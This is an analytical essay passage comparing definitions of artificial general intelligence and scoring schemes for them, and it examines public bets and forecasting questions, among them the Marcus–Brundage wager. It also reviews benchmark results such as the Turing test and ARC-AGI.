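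Changing prices also cause difficulty for definitions based on economically valuable work. Once software can keep accounts for almost nothing, people pay much less for bookkeeping, and its share of economically valuable work shrinks. A machine could therefore reduce the value of the tasks it was supposed to master. A poverty line set relative to median income has a similar problem when the median moves. One remedy is to use a fixed list of jobs, valued at their pay in a particular year.

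The strongest objection to the charter is Marcus's example of automating every job with a separate program for each. A thousand specialist programs could together outperform people at most paid work, although none of them could do a second job. Such a collection seems to qualify under the charter because its definition uses the plural "systems". Changing this to "a single system" would answer the objection, but the definition would then need a rule for when several programs behind one interface count as a single system.

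A collection of narrow programs would still matter a great deal to the people whose jobs it replaced. The charter's definition is therefore reasonable for someone concerned about employment, but poor for judging whether a machine has general intelligence.

### Levels of performance

Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" uses a series of levels instead of a single threshold. Subasioglu and Subasioglu describe it as a classification by performance and generality, running from "Emerging" (comparable to an unskilled human) to "Superhuman" (better than all humans). Two people can then agree that a system is superhuman at chess and emerging at cooking without first agreeing on whether to call it AGI.

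Ranking machines against people also has weaknesses. As with Marcus's definition, the result depends on which people one chooses. Ranks also don't show the size of a gap, since a machine that narrowly beats the best human and one that is a thousand times better share the top rank. Grading generality requires a list of tasks and a decision about how many a machine may fail.

Subasioglu and Subasioglu object more fundamentally that all these standards, including the charter and Turing's test, concern what a system does and ignore how it does it, so they give researchers no idea what to build. They instead propose requirements for the machine's internal organisation. For example, the machine should combine its senses in one shared representation and revise its knowledge without being retrained.

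Legg and Hutter take the opposite position. They discuss the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine that passes the Turing test by looking up every reply in a gigantic table. They argue that how well a machine works is what matters, and that any understanding that makes a difference will appear in its performance. This is persuasive for predicting what a machine can do, but less helpful to a scientist who wants to know whether a machine thinks as people do. Subasioglu and Subasioglu separate human-like processes from human-level results. They also concede that "True Intelligence", their name for what they want, is a loaded term, and that they don't know whether meeting all their requirements would be enough.

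### Ten human abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) has the most detailed scoring scheme. Its 33 authors include Marcus and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. The paper defines AGI as a system that at least equals a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill in using them. It uses tests of human intelligence to specify those abilities.

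Hendrycks and colleagues start from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of test results. People who do well on one vocabulary test usually do well on another, so psychologists group such tests under a single ability. The theory includes broad abilities, each made up of narrower ones. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted ten broad abilities for machines and gave each 10% of the total score.

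They then divided each 10% among narrower skills. In on-the-spot reasoning, for example, induction (finding the rule behind a pattern) counts for 4%, deduction and working out what other people believe for 2% each, and planning and adaptation for 1% each. GPT-5 scored 7% out of this 10%, with half marks for induction, none for adaptation and full marks for the rest.

| Ability (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
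|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

Both models scored zero for long-term memory storage, meaning that neither could retain new information from one occasion to the next. In a sample question, the system has to summarise the ending of a novel draft that the user showed it the day before. Both models also scored zero for avoiding made-up facts, which is why they got only 4% for retrieval.

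Companies can disguise such gaps. A model that can't remember yesterday's work can reread it each day if its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, is large enough. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions". They argue that rereading takes a lot of computation and fails on tasks that build up over days or weeks. Under OpenAI's charter, the workaround wouldn't matter as long as the job got done.

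The scheme is a set of task descriptions with examples, and people mark the answers. Examiners can reword a question or use the best new test available, which gives some protection against contamination, but two examiners can give different scores. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues still listed total scores for only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on their project website. They had written in 2025 that a score of 100% was unlikely within the next year, but without a score for a newer model it is hard to know how far models still are from 100%.

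The definition leaves out physical skills because it is meant to measure the mind, not the quality of a machine's limbs. A perfect score would therefore not show that a machine could cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, which is one of the tests Marcus proposed to Musk. The definition also leaves out economic value, on the grounds that the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent. That argument works against defining AGI by profit, but it is weaker against the definition in OpenAI's charter, because an iPhone does not outperform people at most jobs.

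### How should the ten scores be combined?

Hendrycks and colleagues add the ten scores, which is the same as taking their arithmetic mean on a scale of 0 to 100%. A system that is perfect on nine abilities but scores zero on long-term memory storage gets 90%. It would get 0% under the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, or under the minimum, which counts only the weakest ability.

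Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that the arithmetic mean is the wrong choice because it lets strengths make up for severe weaknesses. Reasoning depends on working memory, and learning depends on storage, so a failure in one ability ought to reduce the value of the others. He uses a family of averages that includes all the rules above:

M(p) = (the mean of sᵢ^p)^(1/p)

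Here sᵢ is the score on ability i, and p controls how far a high score can compensate for a low one. Setting p to 1 gives the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, and p = −1 gives the harmonic mean, which is stricter still. When p is a very large negative number, the result is close to the lowest score.

The rules diverge most when the weakest score is near zero. The following figures are for a system with 100% on nine abilities.

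| Tenth ability | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 90.1% | 63.1% | 9.2% | 1% |
| 30% | 93% | 88.7% | 81.1% | 30% |

Going from no memory to almost no memory raises the geometric mean from 0 to 63%, although a user would hardly notice the improvement. The geometric mean therefore gives too much weight to the first step away from zero, while the arithmetic mean hides a catastrophic weakness.

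Fourati averages M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1. By this measure GPT-4 scores 7% and GPT-5 scores 24%. He gives GPT-5's arithmetic mean as 58%, one point higher than the figure in the table from Hendrycks and colleagues. Most of the drop from 58% to 24% comes from GPT-5's score of zero for memory storage.

Fourati had to replace that zero with a tiny positive number to make his formulas work, and the choice of number affects some of his results. He reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5, but the true value is 0. With a number a thousand times smaller, the result would have been about 8%. His overall figure is less sensitive to this choice and would fall only from 24% to about 22% with a true zero.

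He also counts it in his favour that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on a difficult reasoning benchmark. This is weak support, because percentages on different tests need not match.

The way abilities are divided matters as much as the formula used to combine their scores. GPT-5 earned 70% of the available marks for on-the-spot reasoning, which Hendrycks and colleagues divide into five skills. Fourati calculates that an unweighted geometric mean of those skills would have given it about 5%, because it scored zero for adaptation. Dividing abilities finely enough will probably produce a zero somewhere, which lowers the whole score under a strict rule.

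A good reason not to adopt the strictest rules is that they would give absurd results for some people. A professor deaf from birth might score close to zero on auditory processing, and the geometric mean or the minimum would then put her general intelligence near zero. Long-term memory is different, since a person who could store nothing new would struggle in almost any job. Whether strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another therefore depends on the abilities, but using a single value of p treats them all alike.

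Hendrycks and colleagues anticipated much of this criticism. They compare the mind to an engine held back by its weakest part, which fits badly with adding up the scores. They warn that the total could mislead, as with a system that scores 90% overall but has a kind of amnesia because it has no memory storage. They describe their equal weights as one reasonable choice among many and recommend publishing all ten scores with the total. This is sound advice for comparing systems, but two people who have bet on whether a machine is AGI need a single answer.

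### One system under each definition

A single hypothetical program does all desk work better than human specialists and without supervision. In the economy of 100 workers described above, desk work is 67% of work by pay and 40% by number of workers. The program scores 100% on nine of the ten human abilities and 0% on the other, long-term memory storage, so its users give it notes every morning. It needs thousands of practice games to play an unfamiliar card game as well as a person does after twenty.

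| Definition | Verdict | What would change or settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | Probably a high score, but nobody can calculate it exactly or say what score is human-level | An agreed reference machine, a workable approximation and a human score |
| Chollet | Below human level at learning the card game, however good its desk work | Learning as much as a person from twenty games |
| Wang | Intelligent in so far as it adapts during the day; no verdict on human level | A scale for comparing degrees of adaptation |
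| OpenAI's charter | AGI if "most" work means most pay; not AGI if it means most workers | A rule for measuring "most" |
| DeepMind's levels | "Superhuman" at desk work, much lower at remembering | A rule for how many kinds of task it may fail |
| Subasioglu and Subasioglu | Falls short, because it cannot build on what it learns | Knowledge that it can revise without retraining |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | 90%, short of the 100% that counts as AGI | Full marks for memory storage |
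| Fourati | About 38% | A score of 30% for memory storage would raise it to about 88% |

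## Why replace a definition with a list of fixed tests?

The same machine can count as AGI under one definition and not under another. Two people who want to bet on the arrival of AGI can avoid this problem by agreeing in advance on a list of tasks that would settle the bet, even if they disagree about what intelligence is.

The *State of AI Report*, which the investor Nathan Benaich publishes every autumn, shows the problem with predicting AGI without fixed tests. The last of its nine predictions for the year from October 2026 is simply "AGI 2027". Jason Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 prediction be graded?"), points out that Benaich did not define AGI. Benaich graded his ten predictions from the previous year, counting two as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. He judges a forecast with several conditions on all of them, not just the easiest, but he can't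 apply that rule to "AGI 2027" because it has no conditions.

### The case for committing in advance

Suppose that in 2029 a single system can follow films and novels and translate mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check, but writes software full of bugs. The rule Marcus offered Musk requires only three passes out of five, so Musk would win. Marcus could not then say that programming had been the real test, and if the system had passed only two tests, Musk could not claim that those two were all he had meant by AGI.

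Betting also makes people put a number on their confidence. "AGI is very likely by 2027" could mean 60% or 99%, and the speaker can choose which they meant after the event. Someone who risks $20,000 to win $2,000 is implicitly claiming a probability of at least 91%.

A written list also lets outsiders judge the outcome. When Marcus challenged Musk again in 2024, one of Marcus's readers asked how he would get Musk to admit that a machine was not AGI, and suggested they would need an objective benchmark. Sceptics also have reasons to commit themselves to specific tests. The essayist Freddie deBoer, in *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects*, says he proposed a bet because nothing else gets people to take scepticism seriously.

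Fixed tests have drawbacks. A company can train its systems for the published tests. Bettors can also predict an event correctly but lose on a technicality in the resolution criteria. *Mantic Monday*, a column on prediction markets, reports that this is common enough to have its own slang term.

A list may also fail to capture generality. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that success on individual tasks is not enough evidence of general intelligence. Marcus has thus bet on the kind of list that he does not accept as proof of AGI. The two positions are compatible if the list is used only to check a forecast, because Marcus would lose the bet if a machine passed the agreed number of tests but could still deny that it was AGI.

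### Moving the goalposts

Moving the goalposts means changing the standard for success after seeing the result. People who think AGI is near, or already here, often accuse sceptics of this. In Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, the writer's friend complains that the standard for humanlike intelligence shifts whenever AI improves. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* that it does, and accuse sceptics of retreating with each new success and always predicting that machines will fail just beyond what they have already achieved.

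Sceptics make the same accusation in reverse. Marcus, in *No Virginia, AGI is not imminent*, warns against lowering standards "just so that big tech can prematurely declare victory". Quattrociocchi and colleagues reply to Chen and colleagues that AGI originally meant robust, flexible competence in new situations, and that others have weakened the term by equating it with high benchmark scores or with doing a large share of paid work.

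Both accusations can be true, since different people have moved the standard in different directions. Changing the standard isn't always dishonest. Someone who thought chess required general intelligence, and saw Deep Blue win without it, had good reason to drop chess as a test. But an honest correction made after the result looks much like an excuse. A dated list of tests at least shows what each side thought beforehand.

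### The 2022 challenge to Musk

Musk gave his date of 2029 in a tweet to Twitter co-founder Jack Dorsey. Marcus published his letter the next day and proposed a $100,000 stake. He adapted the tests from a list that he and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, had just written for someone working with the forecasting site Metaculus. The tests run from those that are easiest for most people to those that require expertise.

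| Test | What the machine must do | What it probes |
|---|---|---|
| Film | Watch a film and say accurately what is going on, including who the characters are and what drives them | Comprehension of events as they unfold |
| Novel | Read a novel and reliably answer questions about plot, character, conflicts and motivations | Inference beyond the literal text |
| Kitchen | Work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen | Physical skill and coping with an unfamiliar place |
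| Code | Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language, or by talking to a non-expert, without just gluing existing libraries together | Working out what someone wants, and staying accurate over a long job |
| Proof | Convert arbitrary published proofs into a symbolic form that a computer can verify | Expert knowledge and exactness |

Marcus himself states the purpose of the film and novel tests. The other entries in the last column are inferences from the wording and the rest of his letter. The film test is his 2014 comprehension challenge, first set out in The New Yorker. The kitchen test extends a benchmark proposed by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, making a cup of coffee.

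Marcus set the threshold at three passes because he reasoned that one or two could not establish the "general" in artificial general intelligence.

Vivek Wadhwa, a technology writer, matched the $100,000, and other backers soon brought the total to $500,000. In *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) report that Goertzel thought the tests would signify real progress. Kevin Kelly, co-founder of the Long Now Foundation, offered to host the bet alongside an older one between Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor. Musk did not reply. Wadhwa and Marcus said he should either take the bet or admit that his forecasts were off-the-cuff hunches.

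Musk's silence is weak evidence that he doubted his forecast. Wadhwa and Marcus concede that half a million dollars is trivial to him, so he had little to gain from the bet and risked public embarrassment if he lost. Since nobody took the other side, only Marcus and his backers committed to the list.

The three-of-five rule also let Musk win without a robot. That mattered because tasks that are easier for people can be harder for machines. In October 2024, Metaculus forecasters gave a 27% chance that AI would pass the kitchen test before 2030, according to Barnett's question page, *Will an AI be able to work as a competent cook*. They gave 88% for the code test and 83% for the proof test, although far more people can cook than can do either of those tasks.

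Musk made a stronger prediction in April 2024, when he told the head of Norway's sovereign wealth fund that AI would probably be smarter than any one human around the end of 2025 (Morris, 2024, *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*). In *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*, Marcus writes that he offered to bet $1 million against this and that the investor Damion Hankejh raised the offer to $10 million.

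This offer came without a list of tests, but a few days later Marcus's *Superhuman AGI is not nigh* gave fourteen examples of things he doubted AI could do by the deadline. Ordinary people do eleven of them, such as learning a new video game or looking after children in an unfamiliar home. The other three were writing Pulitzer-caliber books, writing Oscar-caliber screenplays and making Nobel-caliber discoveries. Musk's claim was so strong that Marcus could have won with just one task that the best humans could do and AI could not. Musk again did not respond, even when The Wall Street Journal asked him.

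### The bet with Brundage

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, did accept a bet. He had left OpenAI in October 2024 after six years and expected rapid progress. On 30 December 2024, he and Marcus published the terms in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, which draws on both of Marcus's earlier lists but leaves out physical tasks. They did not want the result to depend on unpredictable advances in hardware, and Brundage had paid less attention to robotics.

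| | Task | Human standard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Watch a new mainstream film, follow its twists, know when to laugh, summarise it without spoilers or inventions, and answer questions about it | Ordinary adult |
| 2 | Read new mainstream novels and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text | Ordinary adult |
| 3 | Write engaging brief biographies and obituaries without obvious fabrications | Ordinary adult |
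| 4 | Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it | Ordinary adult |
| 5 | Write cogent, persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Expert |
| 6 | Reliably write bug-free code of more than 10,000 lines, on the same terms as in 2022 | Expert |
| 7 | Write Pulitzer-caliber books, both fiction and non-fiction | Most proficient humans |
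| 8 | Write Oscar-caliber screenplays | Most proficient humans |
| 9 | Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries | Most proficient humans |
| 10 | Convert arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form suitable for symbolic verification | Most proficient humans |

Tasks 7, 8 and 9 allow little or no human involvement. If AI can perform at least eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses. Both agree that eight passes would be strong evidence of generality.

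A panel that both men accept will decide the outcome, with broad discretion. The judges may consult anyone they like and take months to reach a decision. They must determine whether each task is technically feasible at a modest cost, which the terms put at about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. Brundage therefore doesn't lose a task merely because no company expected to profit from building a system for it.

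The allowance for all ten tasks comes to $10 million and 100 person-weeks, or nearly two years of one person's work. The published terms do not specify who would pay for such trials, and the stakes total only $22,000. If no company has attempted a task, the judges may have to estimate what a well-funded attempt would have achieved, and the result would then depend on the kind of expert opinion that fixed tests are supposed to replace.

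### What the odds imply

Let *p* be the probability that Brundage wins. He breaks even when his expected gain equals his expected loss:

2,000 × *p* = 20,000 × (1 − *p*), so *p* = 20,000 / 22,000, or about 91%.

Both men have also pledged to donate their stakes whoever wins, so the result determines only who chooses the charities. The break-even point stays the same as long as Brundage cares only about the charities he would choose himself. He could direct his own $20,000 without betting, while the bet lets him direct $22,000 if he wins and nothing if he loses. With a 91% chance of winning, he would direct about $20,000 on average.

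The odds are much weaker evidence of what Marcus believes. He should accept them whether he gives Brundage a 1% or an 85% chance of winning, and the terms include a note that readers should not infer his beliefs from the odds. Forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance in January 2025. If they were right, Brundage's expected loss was about $16,300.

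A threshold of eight leaves room for two failures. If each task had a 90% chance of success and the tasks were independent, the probability of at least eight successes would be:

45 × 0.9⁸ × 0.1² + 10 × 0.9⁹ × 0.1 + 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 93%

With an 80% chance for each task, the same calculation gives 68%. On these assumptions Brundage needs about 89% per task to break even.

The tasks are not independent, however. A better general model would probably improve at most of them, and a slowdown in research would affect most of them too. Films and novels call for similar skills, as do books and screenplays, and a strict panel would judge every task strictly. Suppose progress is equally likely to be fast, giving each task a 99% chance, or slow, giving each an 81% chance. Each task still has a 90% chance on average, but the probability of eight or more successes drops from 93% to about 85%, which is below Brundage's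 break-even point.

The tasks also differ greatly in difficulty. Three of the ten are about Pulitzers, Oscars or Nobels, and Brundage needs at least one of them to reach eight. Even if the other seven were certain and these three were independent, he would need about a 55% chance at each of the three to have a 91% chance of succeeding at one or more. If the other seven each had a 95% chance instead, his chance of winning would fall to about 79%.

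This weakens the bet as a test of AGI. Marcus first listed the three prize-level tasks in response to Musk's claim about AI smarter than any one human, which is a higher standard than most definitions of AGI set. Some readers of Marcus and Brundage objected that such achievements would go well beyond AGI. According to Johnson's account for the University of California, Chen and colleagues also do not require revolutionary scientific breakthroughs for general intelligence, and assign them to a superhuman tier that few people reach. A machine could therefore match an educated adult at everything on the list and Brundage could still lose. Seven passes would not be good evidence against generality, although eight would be impressive evidence for it.

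### Did the amendments change the tests?

In June 2024, Marcus added a single-system clause to his 2022 letter. This was mostly a clarification, since he had already written in the letter that the point was to establish generality. The clause could still have changed the winner, but nobody had accepted the offer by then.

The bet with Brundage has a looser rule. "10 completely separate systems" would not count, but developers may tailor a system to a task to some degree, and the judges may rule on how general the successful systems are. Eight passes from two or three systems might therefore be enough. Marcus used the stricter standard in a forecast, recorded in *2025 in AI predictions*, that no single system would solve more than four of the ten tasks by the end of 2025.

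The mathematics task changed more. Daniel Litt, a mathematician, raised concerns about it and discussed them with Davis, who had framed the challenge. A recent proof may rest on hundreds of pages of earlier work that nobody has translated into symbolic form, and a machine might have to translate all of that first. Under the amendment, the judges use only papers whose theorems and definitions are already in libraries of formal mathematics, or can be connected to them by reading at most *N* extra pages. The machine has to succeed on all 20 papers, which come from different areas of mathematics.

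Marcus and Brundage call this "softening/clarifying". Excluding papers that rest on unformalised work makes the task easier, and the sample of 20 gives "arbitrary" a definite meaning. The value of *N*, one of the new limits, is still to be announced. Getting all 20 right is also demanding, since a system that succeeds on 97% of such papers has about a 54% chance (0.97²⁰) of doing so. It would need to succeed on about 99.5% of papers to have a 90% chance of passing.

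A different reading of "arbitrary" produces a very different test. A user of Manifold, a site where people bet mostly play money on future events, wrote a question based on the 2022 version. *In 2029, will any AI be able to take an arbitrary proof* requires a system to translate at least 75% of the proofs posted that year in the mathematics sections of arXiv, an online archive of research papers. Those proofs are probably harder on average, because the question has no exemption for unformalised background. But a system with a 75% chance of success on each paper in Marcus and Brundage's sample would have only about a 0.3% chance of getting 20 out of 20.

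The third amendment requires biographies and obituaries to match the length and quality of those in The New York Times. Marcus and Brundage call this a clarification. The length requirement does clarify the task, since "brief" could mean a paragraph or several pages. The quality requirement probably makes the task harder, because an obituary can be engaging and accurate without being good enough for that newspaper. It is also hard to reconcile with their description of the task as something one might expect of ordinary adults.

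### Words that still need a judge

"Reliably" appears in both lists without a number. Other bets have defined it. *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, for instance, sets an error rate below 1% for a robot loading and unloading dishes. Marcus and Brundage do not say how many films, novels or programs the judges should try. One of their readers complained that the bet was open to cherry-picking because a single legal brief without invented cases could be a fluke. The judges can prevent this by testing each system repeatedly, but the terms do not require this.

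"Bug-free" is too strict if taken literally, since large professional programs usually contain bugs. Manifold's *In 2029, will any AI be able to construct "reasonably" bug-free code* calls the word "silly" and "untestable", and accepts code with no more bugs than a human programmer's. It also allows as much use of existing libraries as programmers normally make. The figure of 10,000 lines is also inexact. A reader of Marcus and Brundage noted that an operating system's core is much harder to write than a blogging site, and that some programming languages pack far more logic into a line than others.

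The term "competent cook" raises similar questions. A person might count as competent after making a decent omelette, or only after making dinner for six. They could also reasonably need extra time in an unfamiliar kitchen to find the pans. Judges would need to set a menu, a time limit and a rule about asking for help.

The film and novel tests need questions and an agreed way to mark the answers. Manifold's *By 2029, will any AI be able to read a novel* commits to using only a novel published after the system's training and to supplying the whole text, which reduces the risk of contamination. Its author also had to decide whether "in 2029" meant the start or the end of the year, and chose the end. Some films leave important events uncertain, so the correct answer may be that nobody can tell. Marcus told a reader that he would accept that answer if it included the considerations on each side.

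"Pulitzer-caliber" and "Nobel-caliber" depend most on judgement. Prize committees disagree about books, and scientists may need decades to see how important a discovery was, but the panel is supposed to finish within months. One reader suggested mixing AI-written books with prize-winning ones and asking judges to tell them apart. This would stop them from marking a book down because a machine wrote it, but it would test whether the book resembles a prize-winner more than whether it is as good. The judges would also need to know how many drafts the machine produced. If an editor picked one superb novel out of thousands of bad ones, the judges could fail it under the requirement of "little or no human involvement".

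## What has happened when fixed tests were passed?

The Marcus–Brundage bet runs until the end of 2027, but AI systems have already passed several older fixed tests. Most of the people who set those tests did not conclude that AGI had arrived. Some decided they had chosen a poor test, and others had warned beforehand that passing would not be enough.

### A bet against short timelines

In April 2022, a post on LessWrong estimated a more than 30% chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, who both worked on forecasting AI progress, thought this estimate was much too high. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, they listed seven milestones and bet that no more than one would happen by a given date. Barnett later reviewed the list and was embarrassed by most of it.

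| Milestone | Barnett's later view |
|---|---|
| More than 80% on every subject in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects | Guessing alone scores 25%, so 80% need not mean high competence |
| More than 90% on MATH, a set of school competition problems, without a calculator | About four in five of the problems are routine |
| More than 80% on the competition-level programming problems in APPS, at the first attempt | Incorrect programs can pass the automatic checks |
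| A gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Probably easier than he had been told |
| A single training run costing $1 billion or using more than 10³⁰ calculations | The existing trend already pointed to it |
| A robot that washes dishes and puts them away at close to human speed without breaking any | Still a good test |
| Tesla software that makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Most people drive further than that in a lifetime |

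Barnett and Besiroglu offered even odds for 1 January 2026 and odds of 3 to 1 in their own favour for 1 January 2030. A reader called Tomás B. took the earlier bet, with $500 on each side. Nathan Helm-Burger took the later one and risked $1,500 to win $500.

In the 2030 bet, by the same break-even calculation as for the Marcus–Brundage bet, Barnett and Besiroglu needed only a 25% chance that at most one milestone would happen by then, while Helm-Burger needed to be at least 75% sure of two or more. Barnett said at the time that he expected to lose and took the bet because the odds were good. As one reader objected, somebody could give the original post's scenario a 30% chance and still sensibly refuse the bet, so a lack of takers would not have shown that people secretly doubted short timelines.

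Barnett's doubts began within months, when Google's Minerva model scored more than 50% on MATH. He had relied on other people's descriptions of the problems as hard, but when he downloaded them he found that a large share needed only routine calculation. The earlier record of 6.9%, which had made MATH look difficult, came from GPT-2, a small model even then. Barnett lowered his estimate of his chance of winning to 50% for 2026 and 25% for 2030, and by November he thought he would probably lose.

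Barnett conceded on 16 March 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The model averaged 86.4% on MMLU, but Barnett doubted that it had passed 80% in every subject, so he had not yet lost under the written terms. He preferred to pay early rather than spend years hearing people declare victory. Besiroglu conceded on 23 December 2023.

Barnett said after the Minerva result that he had learned more about MATH than about language models. One critic disagreed, arguing that because a small model had held the old record, larger models had probably had unused ability all along. The critic argued that anyone who had underestimated that ability had a reason to expect faster progress in general.

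Barnett did revise his wider forecasts. For a machine that scores very highly on college exams, his median date moved from about 2030 to 2025. For AI that radically transforms the human condition, it moved from about 2070 to 2047, with regulation and war among the possible causes of delay. Both changes are large, so he treated the loss as evidence about more than benchmarks.

The seven milestones were better suited to refuting short timelines than to confirming them. If AI had reached at most one by 2026, it would have been hard to argue that dangerous general systems were close. But Barnett and Besiroglu would lose if AI reached two, and both could be exams. Their loss therefore did not show whether a machine could put away dishes or drive safely. Barnett thought that even reaching all seven would fall well short of AGI.

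### Two forecasting questions

Two Metaculus questions each require a single unified system to succeed at several tasks. The older one, from January 2020, is now called *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020). An earlier copy is titled *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, so Metaculus added "weakly" later. The newer question omits that word and sets harder tasks.

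| | "Weakly general AI" | "First general AI system" |
|---|---|---|
| Human standard | A typical college-educated person could easily do everything | At least some people could do everything |
| Conversation | A Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, a text-only award in a former chatbot contest | A two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try to expose the machine |
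| Knowledge and language | 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, sentences in which common sense decides what a pronoun refers to | At least 75% on every MMLU subject and 90% on average |
| Other work on a computer | A 75th-percentile score in the mathematics part of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, with fewer than ten such exams in the training data | 90% on the interview-level problems in APPS, at the first attempt |
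| Action | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a complicated model car from written instructions |

Metaculus uses "unified" to mean that the parts must work together. For example, the system that plays *Montezuma's Revenge* should also be able to report its progress in words. This excludes a chatbot and a game-playing program that only share a name.

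The median forecast for the arrival of weakly general AI kept moving later while AI systems improved. When a Manifold user opened *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, the Metaculus median was 18 October 2025. It was 14 October 2026 in December 2024, 19 April 2027 in August 2025, and 23 August 2028 on Metaculus's July 2026 list of AGI questions. Each of the last three medians was about two years away at the time.

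Part of the explanation is arithmetical. In December 2024, forecasters gave the event a 25% chance of happening before September 2025, 50% before mid-October 2026 and 75% before May 2029. When September 2025 arrived without it, the dates that held the first 25 points of probability were ruled out. Half of the remaining 75 points lay before the old 62.5% mark, so that mark should have become the new median. If the probability was spread evenly between the old 50% and 75% marks, the new median was late January 2028.

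The actual median in August 2025 was nine months earlier than the passage of time alone would imply, so forecasters had become more optimistic even though the published date had slipped by six months. The same calculation for the following year gives a median in the summer of 2029, but the actual median was August 2028.

The criteria probably contributed too. One Manifold user bet against weakly general AI by the end of 2025 because of the *Montezuma's Revenge* and "unified system" requirements. Developers would also struggle to show that a large language model had been trained on no more than ten SAT exams, which is the limit. None of these trials is commercially useful, so a system that could pass may already exist without having been tested on the whole list under the stated conditions. The forecast therefore depends partly on whether anyone will run the tests.

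In July 2026, the median forecast for the first general AI system was October 2032, about four years after the date for the weak question. Some people doubt that even this stronger question would identify AGI. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* raises the concern that a rigid model, unable to create new capabilities for itself, might satisfy the criteria. The price on the Manifold question implied a 76% chance that the answer would be yes, but only a handful of people had traded, so the number means little.

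### Passing the Turing test

Both Metaculus questions include a Turing test. In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, reported that a language model had passed one. Each judge held two five-minute written conversations at once, one with a person and one with a machine, and then said which was the person. The judges were students in one experiment and paid online participants in the other.

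Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human, rather than the real person, 73% of the time. Meta's Llama 3.1 got 56%, close to an even split. ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that mostly turns the user's statements into questions, got 23%, and GPT-4o got 21%.

GPT-4.5 and Llama were instructed to play someone young, rather introverted and familiar with internet slang. Without those instructions, GPT-4.5's result fell to 36%. The model had the same knowledge and reasoning ability in both conditions, so the difference came from its manner. The result with instructions is a real pass of the test Turing described, but five minutes with an untrained judge is far easier than two hours with one who is trying to expose the machine.

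### ARC-AGI and its three versions

The first two versions of ARC-AGI consist of François Chollet's coloured-grid puzzles. A puzzle might show several examples in which every closed outline gets filled with yellow, then a new grid with two closed outlines and one with a gap. The correct answer fills the two closed outlines and leaves the third empty. An answer with even one wrong square is counted as wrong.

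Chollet designed the puzzles to test learning, so a good memory is not enough to solve them. Each has its own rule, and the puzzles used for scoring are hidden. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report by the non-profit foundation that now runs the tests, describes the aim as "easy for humans, hard for AI".

AI systems have overtaken each version faster than the one before:

- Version 1 came out in 2019. It was December 2024 before OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more computing. By June 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* had Claude Fable 5 at 98.5%.
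- Version 2 came out in March 2025. The best entry in that year's public competition scored 24%, according to ARC Prize, and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 37.6%. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 scored 92.5%.
- Version 3 came out on 25 March 2026, when the best AI system scored 0.26%, as ARC Prize (2026) announced. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reported that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were still below 1%. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in early July, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% two weeks later, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% or 99.9% in September, depending on the set-up.

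Version 3 replaces the puzzles with small video games on a 64-by-64 grid. The player gets no instructions and has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. Each level combines the same mechanics in a harder way. According to *Schema* (2026), 25 of the games are public, 55 are semi-private, for tests that the organisers run themselves, and 55 are private, for the competition.

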